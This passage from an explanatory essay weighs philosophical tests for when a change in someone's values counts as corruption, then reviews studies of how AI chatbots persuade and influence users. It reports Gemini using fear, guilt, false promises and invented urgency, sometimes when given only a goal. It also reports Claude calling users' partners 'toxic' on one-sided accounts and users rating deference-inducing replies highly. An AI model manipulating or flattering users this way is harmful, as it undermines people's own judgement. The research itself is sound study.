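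This supports the reasons-responsiveness test, which Elsa failed because her cult would have made her love polka just as easily. It is also a stronger objection than the one about polka, because loyalty and ambition can't each matter more than the other, whereas jazz and polka might both be worth loving.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses a similar criterion, on which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He notes that people who are attached to their home town would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there, which doesn't seem to make their attachment illegitimate. He worries more about influences that work only because of their content. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and a different message wouldn't have the same effect.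 An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. She can't use the arithmetic about the cult to work out which view is right.

### No answer key

To decide whether to trust the novel, the altruist would need to know how often books like it lead people to the right values. The same problem arises for methods that seem healthy. Suppose that several weeks of attentive listening make people love 60 per cent of the music that is worth loving and 10 per cent of the music that isn't. If Daniel began by thinking that jazz was as likely to be worth loving as not, then coming to love it should raise his confidence that it is worth loving to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. That would be a good reason to trust his new taste, but somebody has to find out the two percentages first, and the obvious way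 is to try the method on music already known to be worth loving or not.

We can check a thermometer against melting ice and a weather forecaster against the weather, but we have no agreed standard to check values against. Friends who came to love jazz by listening to it will say that listening works, while someone who thinks jazz is noise will cite them as proof that it doesn't. So although people who disagree about values can agree that the cult's method is worthless, they may not be able to agree on how good any better method is.

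One way round this, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Nick Beckstead, is to find out which ways of reasoning work in subjects with known answers, such as physics and mathematics, and then apply them to values. This is persuasive for sleep deprivation, since exhausted people make mistakes in arithmetic and it is reasonable to distrust the values they form in that state too. It is less persuasive for emotion. Calm people may be better at arithmetic, but the magistrate who stopped pitying prisoners' children could have been calm. Carlsmith asks why we should trust calm judgments about values over heated ones, and why simplicity should be a virtue in ethics just because it is one in science. Simpler scientific theories may be more likely to be true, but that is no reason to prefer simplicity in ethics if there is no independent truth about values.

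Another option is to test ways of reasoning against moral judgements that nobody disputes. If a way of reasoning leads people to approve of torturing children for fun, that is an excellent reason to distrust it, and most people probably check their moral reasoning like this. However, the test favours common opinion. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, it would have counted against the reasoning of the first people to reject it.

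### Losing sight of the truth

Moral realists, who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, can define corruption as a loss of sensitivity to moral truth. On this definition, Marta's change is corruption because she used to see that other people's suffering matters and has reasoned her way into no longer seeing it. JoJo fails to see it because of his upbringing.

Hugo's case depends on what the kidnappers did to him. He may now feel sick when he sees someone cry, and cancel the debts to make the feeling stop. If so, he behaves better but understands no more than before. Or he may notice, for the first time, what his loans do to families. A realist could then say that his sensitivity has improved, even though the kidnappers wronged him. The realist definition has the advantage of separating these two cases, since a simple process criterion would condemn both changes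 and a simple content criterion would approve of both.

Realists disagree about what moral truths are. According to *The despair of normative realism bot*, non-naturalists think normative facts are in some sense "over and above" facts about the natural world. Naturalists deny this. In *Moral realism*, Railton (1986) argues that facts about what is valuable can help cause people's beliefs and actions, as other natural facts do. If he is right, we can ask whether a person came to value something *because* it was good.

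Both sides in a moral dispute can use the realist definition against each other. If Marta loses her faith, a believer will say she has lost sight of the truth, and an atheist will say she has seen it. A realist can fairly reply that a definition can be correct even if we can't use it as a test. Gold was the element with 79 protons long before anyone could count protons. But people could already recognise gold fairly well by its weight and colour, whereas the believer and the atheist also disagree about which signs would show that a value is correct.

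Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma", from 2006, raises a deeper doubt. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, including their concern for their own children. If this influence had nothing to do with moral truth, our values could be mostly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists might answer that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not such care is objectively good.

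Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a family of arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that shows them to be defective. They note that if these arguments succeed, human values need drastic revision. A realist may then have to say that everyone starts out insensitive to much of the truth about value. If so, Elsa's cult could hardly have corrupted her by making her lose a sensitivity she never had.

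### Putting the right values into autonomy

Substantive theories of autonomy build only some content into the idea of self-government, so they don't need a complete theory of what is valuable. Stoljar's version restricts what an autonomous person can prefer. A weaker version requires only that she have certain attitudes towards herself. Benson, for example, came to think that a free agent must regard herself as worthy to act and to answer for what she does. This requirement explains what is wrong when a physician's wife accepts that she is too unstable to judge anything, and it commits us to very little ethics beyond the claim that people shouldn't think themselves worthless.

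Marta thinks very highly of herself, though, so she easily meets Benson's requirement. Philosophers developed these theories mainly to understand people who accept bad treatment, so they are much less useful for understanding people who begin to treat others badly. Adding a rule that no autonomous person values cruelty might excuse Marta for the change that people want to blame her for, because autonomy is closely tied to responsibility. It would be simpler to say that she is autonomous but her values are wrong.

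A substantive theory can work when everyone involved accepts the content it adds. Aid workers and the women they advise may well agree that nobody should think herself worthless. They are less likely to agree about seclusion or obedience to a husband, so a rule about either would take one side.

### How can a standard be wrong?

If there are no moral truths, it is unclear what a corrupted value could be wrong about. In a 2018 post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that human values might give bad results on unusual inputs, as image-recognition software does, and a reader asked what that could mean. When software labels a photograph of a turtle as a rifle, people can point out that it shows a turtle. But a person's values are the standard she judges by, so the reader couldn't see how they could be incorrect. The reader accepted that values can be inconsistent, conflict with each other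 and change, but thought these were different problems.

Dai said he wasn't sure how to state the idea formally. He first answered that people's values probably make sense only in a small range of situations and give more or less random results outside it. He didn't think it right to treat those random results as what someone really values. The reader replied that every basic value is arbitrary in the sense that nothing further justifies it. The reader expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. If someone then argued the reader into a ranking, that seemed more like a change of belief than a change of values.

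Dai answered that some values still seem less arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that someone learned as a child, and values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value someone has because a cosmic ray once hit her brain. He thought random extrapolations were more like the cosmic ray case. He also partly accepted the point about alien situations. People apply their values to mental models of the world, so they can't evaluate a situation if they can't form a model of it. These models can also go wrong in familiar situations. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities succeed because they fool the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation does. He hoped that philosophical reasoning might reveal a right way to extend our values to new situations, or show whether there is an objective morality.

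The charity example is convincing, and it doesn't depend on any moral truth. The donor wants to help people and is wrong about whether she is helping them. But that is a mistaken belief, so the example supports the reader's view that the values themselves aren't mistaken. The cosmic ray example is closer to a corrupted value. Still, that value seems alien because of where it came from, and childhood values also have causes that nobody chose.

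Street's more systematic answer is constructivism, the view that no values are correct independently of what people value. A person's value is mistaken if it doesn't withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values, given the facts. The reader was therefore right that we can't measure a person's standard against anything outside it, but any part of the standard can be wrong when judged by the rest. Suppose Marta still loves her daughter and would be appalled if anyone treated the girl with contempt for being ill. If Marta has no grounds for treating other people's illnesses differently, she may be making a mistake by her own standards, and we can say so without settling any ethical dispute.

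If Marta's cruelty conflicts with nothing else she values, constructivists have to say that she isn't making a mistake. Street accepts this even for the "ideally coherent Caligula", the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent person who aims to make others suffer. Street argues that such a person would be extremely unlike any real human being. That is probably true, and it makes her view easier to accept, because most cruel people care about something that conflicts with their cruelty.

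Constructivism is less useful for judging changes. Early in Hugo's conditioning, his new pity clashes with nearly everything else he values, so it counts as a mistake. If the kidnappers continue until he is ashamed of his trade and admires gentle people, the clash disappears and his pity no longer counts as a mistake. As with Frankfurt's theory, a half-finished manipulation looks worse than a thorough one. Using Hugo's earlier values as the standard raises the same problem as letting the young Russian judge the older one.

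### The fully informed self

Another participant in Dai's discussion described people's responses as bad from the perspective of the idealised selves they endorse. Philosophers have developed this idea in detail. Railton, as quoted by Loeb (1995), holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about himself and his situation and reasoned without error. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that Railton calls these desires objective interests, which are meant to rest on natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions.

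Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The relevant desires are those the informed self has for the actual one, not for itself. For example, a version of me who knew everything about chess wouldn't want chess lessons, but he might well want me to take some. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this type "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

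Lonnie might also drink some clear fluids by chance, feel better, and gradually come to want them when he is ill. His desire would then have changed because the fluids were good for him. This is a promising account of healthy change, and it fits the hospice worker if his growing patience improved his life and he kept it partly for that reason. It doesn't fit Elsa's love of jazz, because the cult would have produced that love even if it did her no good.

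Richard Brandt called an existing desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts it with the relevant information. Murphy (1999) quotes his definition of an irrational desire as one that can't survive "clear and repeated judgments about established facts". David Lewis held in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it, and that a thing is good if we would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He allowed that people might end up valuing different things.

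These theories seem to avoid the dilemma. They start from the person's own psychology and add only facts, logic and imagination, yet they still allow her present values to be mistaken. We could ask whether a fully informed Marta would want the actual Marta to be cruel, or whether Elsa would still love jazz if she fully understood how she came to love it. But we still have to decide whether to give the information to the Elsa who had never met the cult or to the Elsa who loves it. The choice doesn't matter if both would end up with the same values, but if they wouldn't, we can't choose without already knowing whether the cult corrupted her.

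David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have all the information at once, because some lives depend on not knowing about others. An adviser who has sampled every modern pleasure can't know at first hand what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never heard of them. The adviser might instead live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that we should trust a person's judgement after such an experience. He also worried that an adviser this superior might regard an ordinary human life as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and think the actual person better off dead.

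Rosati objects that people with different characters respond differently to the same facts. Suppose a timid man wants to know whether mountaineering would be good for him. If his adviser is also timid, knowing everything about mountains may only frighten the adviser more. If the adviser is bold enough to feel the appeal of climbing, he is no longer much like the man, and it is unclear why the man should accept his opinion. We also can't say that the adviser should have whichever character sees the value of climbing accurately, because we were relying on the adviser to tell us what that value is.

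### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed strongly enough, and people would also have a say in how it worked them out.

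Yudkowsky's simplest case resembles Lonnie's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this wouldn't help Fred much by handing him box A. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would deepen as Fred matured, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his earlier decision. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred really wants.

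Most people will agree about Fred, but the same reasoning gives an unpleasant result when applied to the prison guard who despises himself for pitying his prisoners. If he became more like the person he wishes to be, he would lose his pity. In Yudkowsky's scheme, other people's wishes would probably outweigh his, but this doesn't help us decide whether the guard's loss of pity would be growth or corruption.

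Yudkowsky gives three reasons for caution about trusting an idealised self, which he calls distance, spread and muddle. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the idealised self's wish to the actual person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the wish; at a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first; at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far the result contradicts itself, as when someone doesn't want a banana if he gets one but complains if he doesn't get one.

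The further the idealised self is from the present one, the less power it should have to recommend something, though it keeps much more of its power to object. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He recommends even more restraint when humans help each other. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer.

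These precautions would protect people from many bad extrapolations, but they don't settle which changes count as improvements. For example, Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social influences that make people nicer, and he allows it to leave out others, such as a search for the most appealing trashy television show. That choice is reasonable, but making it already requires a judgment about which influences are good.

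### Which better self?

Carlsmith generalises this objection. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and he can explain its appeal only by saying that it is "kind of like happiness". When ordinary Joe feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an appalling mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or become an alien whose tastes no longer have any authority over ordinary Joe.

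Full information doesn't determine a single galaxy Joe either, because the order in which a person learns things may matter. Suppose a young woman will eventually read the egoist novel and also spend a year caring for dying patients. She may find the patients tiresome if she reads the novel first, or find the novel shallow if she cares for the patients first. Her values would then depend on the order, even though she ends up with the same information either way.

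We need to choose between procedures, and Carlsmith examines three ways to do so. One is to find a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks. He considers giving the person full information the most plausible candidate, but people's values conflict, and more facts may not settle which values should take priority. Adding traits such as empathy or calm would help, but choosing which traits to add requires a value judgement.

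It isn't obvious that more reflection improves people's values. In another discussion, someone told Dai that reflection is dangerous and gut feelings are the safety check, since a grand theory might imply that a whole class of people should be killed, despite a gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings developed in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. He later suggested using each as a check on the other, which is sensible but doesn't settle which to trust when they disagree.

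Carlsmith's next option is to let the person use her present values to choose the procedure. However, she may be undecided between procedures, and this option also treats her views about procedures as beyond criticism. Some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and never exposed them to anything new. Elsa would presumably choose one her cult recommended.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that her idealised self would choose. This is circular, since we need a procedure to find out who that self is. It also isn't enough for a procedure to produce someone who approves of it. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing could do that too.

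He also offers the best defence of appealing to idealised selves, which is that they may agree about a great deal. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can be confident that spending his life on either would be a mistake, even if they disagree about much else. Reaching that conclusion without assuming any moral truth is an achievement. But the selves agree mostly about cases that nobody was unsure about, and "plausible" already excludes the selves that a brainwasher would produce.

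Carlsmith concludes that we should treat hypothetical selves as advisers rather than as authorities. The thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, upset a friend of his. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. This seems right, but it means that someone who wonders whether the egoist novel would corrupt her can't leave the answer to a better version of herself, because she has to decide which version counts as better.

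### Defects that everyone recognises

A more modest approach is to rule out only the defects that people on all sides already recognise, most obviously falsehood, terror and incoherence, and to leave open which values are right. If someone acquired a value because of a lie, because she was terrified, or by overlooking a contradiction she would reject if she noticed it, we can call the change corrupt. We would say of any other change only that nobody has shown it to be corrupt, not that it is authentic.

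The case for including incoherence can be practical. Carlsmith's example is Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she starts with a ticket to New York and will pay $10 for each exchange she prefers. She swaps it for Los Angeles, then for San Francisco, then for New York again, and ends up with her original ticket and $30 less. She doesn't need a theory of good holidays to see that something has gone wrong. But not all inner conflict is like this. A woman who values both her independence and her marriage isn't losing money this way, and making her values perfectly consistent might mean giving up something she loves.

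On this approach, Hugo's change is corrupt if the kidnappers terrified him. Marta's change is not corrupt unless her cruelty contradicts something else she values, and those who object to her cruelty have to argue that it is wrong. This seems right to me, since calling her inauthentic would only be an indirect way of calling her a bad person. The approach also lets believers and atheists make the same complaint when a cult lies to its recruits.

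It barely covers gradual methods that use neither lies nor fear, such as Owen's app, which showed him only true stories. We could count a misleading selection of truths as falsehood, which would cover Owen's case, but the egoist novel would still pass. We could also exclude any method that would work equally well for opposite conclusions, since the arithmetic about the cult doesn't depend on anyone's values. That would catch more manipulators, but not one who only ever has one message.

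Even when people agree that something is a defect, whether it is present sometimes depends on a disputed question. Suppose a preacher describes hell so vividly that a frightened man gives up drinking and comes to value sobriety. An atheist will say that the preacher used both terror and falsehood. But if hell exists, he was warning the man about a real danger, as a parent might frighten a child away from a busy road. An atheist and a believer can agree that it is wrong to frighten people with invented dangers, but they can't agree on whether this preacher did so unless they agree on whether hell exists.

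## How far can AI systems change what people think and value?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week, far more than a preacher can reach in person. Whether chatbots corrupt people's values depends partly on how easily they can change minds. Researchers have measured this carefully for political opinions, but they have much less evidence about values.

### Out-arguing the experts

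*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. The researchers published their plans for all four before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100. A computer then paired each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without saying which. The two exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing final ratings with the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings.

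The researchers gave the human experts plenty of help. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in an earlier persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 fundraising conversations. The most persuasive member of each expert group won £1,000.

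| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated how persuasive each human was, and none scored higher than the AI average.

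The coached debaters had already lost to the AI once. They came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, down from 6.0 for the same comparison before coaching. (The table gives 4.6 for uncoached debaters because it pools the AI's results from several experiments.)

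The researchers found one way to remove the AI's lead over the coached debaters, which was to make it write about as briefly and slowly as they did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to 55 words and 92 seconds on average, its lead fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the slowed AI's conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges and the debaters' lasted 4.7.

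Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from any special insight into what moves people, which makes it very different from a cult that uses drugs and exhaustion.

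The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, more than three times the canvassers' effect.

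### A policy opinion is not a value

These results show that AI models can change what people say about a policy, at least for a short time, but not that anyone's values changed. The researchers told the models to persuade people by giving them information, and the participants may have been like the woman who stopped eating meat when she learned how farms treat animals. A man who opposes a new railway because he thinks it will take money from local buses could raise his rating by 30 points just because an AI convinced him it won't.

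The larger donations may also reflect new information rather than a change in values. The researchers told Claude to explain what a gift to Save the Children could achieve. Someone who gave 20 pence more may always have cared about children and only just learned how much the money could help.

Whether the information was true made surprisingly little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the persuaders' claims and check them against web searches. Some AI models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less so. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion, and participants were almost as likely to feel that an accurate partner had lied to them as an inaccurate one. The correlation between the share of false claims and the sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05, where 0 means no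 relationship and 1 a perfect one.

This is a bad sign for reasons-responsiveness, because many participants would probably have changed their minds just as much if the facts had been different. But they had little opportunity to check anything during a quarter-hour chat with a partner who could produce 300 words at once. Some might have returned to their old opinion if they had later learned that a claim was false. That would make them more like Owen, who ignored any news story that turned out to be untrue, than like someone who had stopped caring whether the claims were accurate.

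There is less evidence about moral views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett for the claim that AI can change people's moral stance. Its title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests a more limited kind of influence. Someone can take an AI's advice about whether to report a dishonest colleague and still care about loyalty and honesty as much as before. To show that her values had changed, researchers would need to find that she also weighed loyalty differently in other situations, and that the change lasted.

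Most of the effects on policy opinions didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, though they found no sign that the AI's remaining lead came from differences in who replied.

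Because a value is a lasting standard, an effect that mostly disappears within a year is probably not a change in values. But the remaining 1.9 points is noticeable for a single conversation, and many people talk to chatbots every day. If these lasting effects added up, seven conversations would leave a shift of about 13 points, as large as the initial effect of one. The total might be much smaller, because people may get used to the arguments or hear the other side between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for further research.

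Their participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger. Outside an experiment, many people would have left the conversation after the second long message. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the human persuaders were, and people are probably more likely to adopt new values from friends and doctors than from strangers.

### Attempts and successes

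The debaters' experiments measured persuasion of every kind, including honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation specifically, which they define as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They tested their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

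Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds, or a choice between two fictional food supplements. After giving an initial opinion, about a third of them read cards that argued mainly for one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side. The researchers explicitly told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

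The researchers measured Gemini's attempts to influence people separately from the results. To count attempts, they used another language model to look for eight tactics in Gemini's messages about public policy, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They had checked this model against human ratings of 499 messages. To measure results, they asked participants for their opinions again and gave them a chance to act on those opinions, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group they didn't know was fictitious.

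Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 per cent of its messages when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal. A model can therefore appeal to guilt or fear without being told to, although here it did have a hidden aim.

However, using more than three times as many manipulative messages didn't make Gemini significantly more effective on public policy. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, and by similar amounts. On investments, both versions also did better than the cards, and the explicit instructions helped only when Gemini was strengthening a view the participant already leaned towards. On supplements, the version with explicit instructions reversed more people's preferences than the version with only a goal or the cards did. But the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The researchers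 suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it repetitive, and that the cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like customer reviews.

The tactics also had mixed results. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group of people or made participants doubt their surroundings. This doesn't show that guilt trips backfire, because Gemini may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting. The researchers also ran many of these comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

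The separation is useful because a model can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change someone's mind by other means. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of results "persuasive" efficacy because manipulation and honest persuasion may both have contributed to the results.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that 30 per cent of people change sides after reading the cards, 40 per cent after talking to the version of Gemini given only a goal, and 40 per cent after talking to the version told to manipulate. Talking to Gemini then changed the minds of an extra 10 per cent of people, but telling it to manipulate did not increase that number. Those extra people may have responded to good arguments, to the occasional guilt trip, or to having someone answer their questions. To find out which, the researchers would need another group who talked to an AI that argued for one side openly and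 fairly.

The opinions in this study also varied in how much they depended on values. Choosing between two sleeping tablets involves them very little. Whether the police should use live facial recognition in public depends partly on how much a person cares about privacy compared with safety. But even here, Gemini could have changed people's minds about how well the technology works rather than about what matters to them. The results also differed substantially between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so figures from British volunteers may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

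### Asking a chatbot who is right

Experiments can show what an AI does to people when researchers tell it to persuade them. In ordinary use, people more often ask for help, and sometimes they ask what they ought to think. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the study used Anthropic's own models to judge the conversations. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations, and outsiders can't check them. The researchers published the instructions they gave the models, which other companies could use to study conversations with their own chatbots.

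The researchers wanted to know whether users were making value judgements that weren't authentic. A transcript seldom shows what someone's authentic values are, so they mainly measured "potential" for distortion, meaning how far a user handed moral judgements over to Claude. They rated this on a scale with four levels:

| Level | What happens | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user work out their own values | A user is thinking of leaving a partner, and Claude asks what feels true to them about the relationship |
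| Mild | The user sometimes asks for a moral opinion but stays in charge | Claude tells a user it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates |
| Moderate | The user regularly checks judgements with Claude, or Claude is very confident about something important | Claude tells a user to obey their parents and study engineering instead of art |
| Severe | The user treats Claude's values as more authoritative than their own | A user asks about divorce, parenting and work, and trusts Claude's judgement over their own |

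This scale measures how much people defer to Claude, not how much Claude changes them. One of the severe examples is a user who asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person. If Claude says yes each time, the user may badly need reassurance but have the same values as before. But suppose a woman argues with Claude for an hour about whether animals matter, loses the argument and gives up meat. The instructions treat persistent disagreement as a sign that a user is thinking for herself, so her conversation would probably rate as "none", even though her values changed.

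The scale also ignores most cases in which Claude agrees with a value the user has already expressed. That seems reasonable for one conversation, since Claude hasn't imposed anything on the user, but repeated agreement could strengthen the value. For example, a man who is slightly contemptuous of his neighbours could become much more so after a hundred conversations in which Claude told him his contempt was understandable.

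A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. To check these ratings, the researchers compared them with human ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, including how vulnerable the user was and how attached to Claude. The model's rating matched the human one exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time.

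The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all those that weren't severe. A separate check on 5,000 conversations found that the first filter had wrongly removed about 12 per cent of those with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The ratings can therefore show roughly how common something is, but not its precise rate.

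Severe potential to distort value judgements was rare, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The rate was slightly higher for beliefs about the facts, at 0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases every day.

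The researchers also used Claude to summarise 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, or what kind of person someone else was. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people to leave them, and users seldom objected. This is worrying because Claude had heard only one side. But a user who asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is manipulative may be trying to learn about him rather than about what she should value in a relationship.

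### What users liked

People can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Researchers examined more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. Users who had actually come to believe something false also gave more favourable ratings than average.

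These ratings matter because companies have often used people's preferences to train their models. If users rate a chatbot highly for telling them who is right, training could teach it to do so more often, even if no one at the company intends to influence users' values. The researchers tested part of this with 360 artificial conversations. They generated 32 replies from Claude to each and scored them with a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies are better. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not greatly increase or reduce the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgement, although users seem to prefer such replies.

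Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Claude or its users may have changed, or users may have had fewer technical failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

### The cases nobody found

For conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no conversation in which a user's value judgements had been distorted.

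There is little reason to think the classifier could recognise every case, so finding none in 1.5 million conversations is not strong evidence that they are very rare. If it did recognise every case, the true rate would almost certainly be below about one in 500,000. The researchers refined their instructions for false beliefs and regretted actions by testing them on a few known examples, but they couldn't find any for value judgements. They report that rated conversations with this kind of distortion received fewer thumbs-up than average, so the classifier must have flagged some in that separate collection. Nobody seems to have established whether those flags were correct.

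The bigger problem is how the researchers defined a case. For value judgements, they relied on signs such as a user saying, in the same conversation, that they regretted or resented listening to Claude. They excluded changes that a user had thoughtfully adopted as their own. This means they wouldn't have counted someone whose values Claude had corrupted but who was glad of the change. Elsa, for example, would have thanked Claude for introducing her to jazz. A test based on regret therefore has the same weakness as one based on endorsement.

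Some people come to regret a change, but usually only after the conversation that caused it. Suppose Claude distorted someone's values in one conversation in 10,000, which would be 150 cases in this sample. If only one in 100 of those users said so before the conversation ended, we would expect 1.5 detectable cases, and a sample of this size would contain none about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that their result isn't evidence that such distortion doesn't happen. They compare the distortion to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later.

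Their results for false beliefs suggest how many cases a test based on regret might miss. The researchers counted a case whenever a user said that Claude had convinced her of something and it was untrue, whether or not she regretted believing it. Most of these users went on believing it, including some who had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Counting only the users who were sorry would therefore have missed most of the cases. The researchers could check beliefs against the facts, but they had no such check for values.

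Regret can also be misleading. Suppose Claude helps a man see that he has treated his brother badly, and he writes to apologise. An hour later his brother sends a cold reply, and the man tells Claude he should never have listened to it. By the researchers' test, his concern for his brother would look like the distortion and his anger would seem to reflect his authentic values, although he may have been thinking more clearly when he wrote the apology.

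## What tests have been proposed for value change caused by AI?

Regret is an unreliable sign that a chatbot has corrupted someone's values, and it comes too late to prevent the change. Chatbot developers need a test they can apply before or during the change.

### Keeping the power to change course

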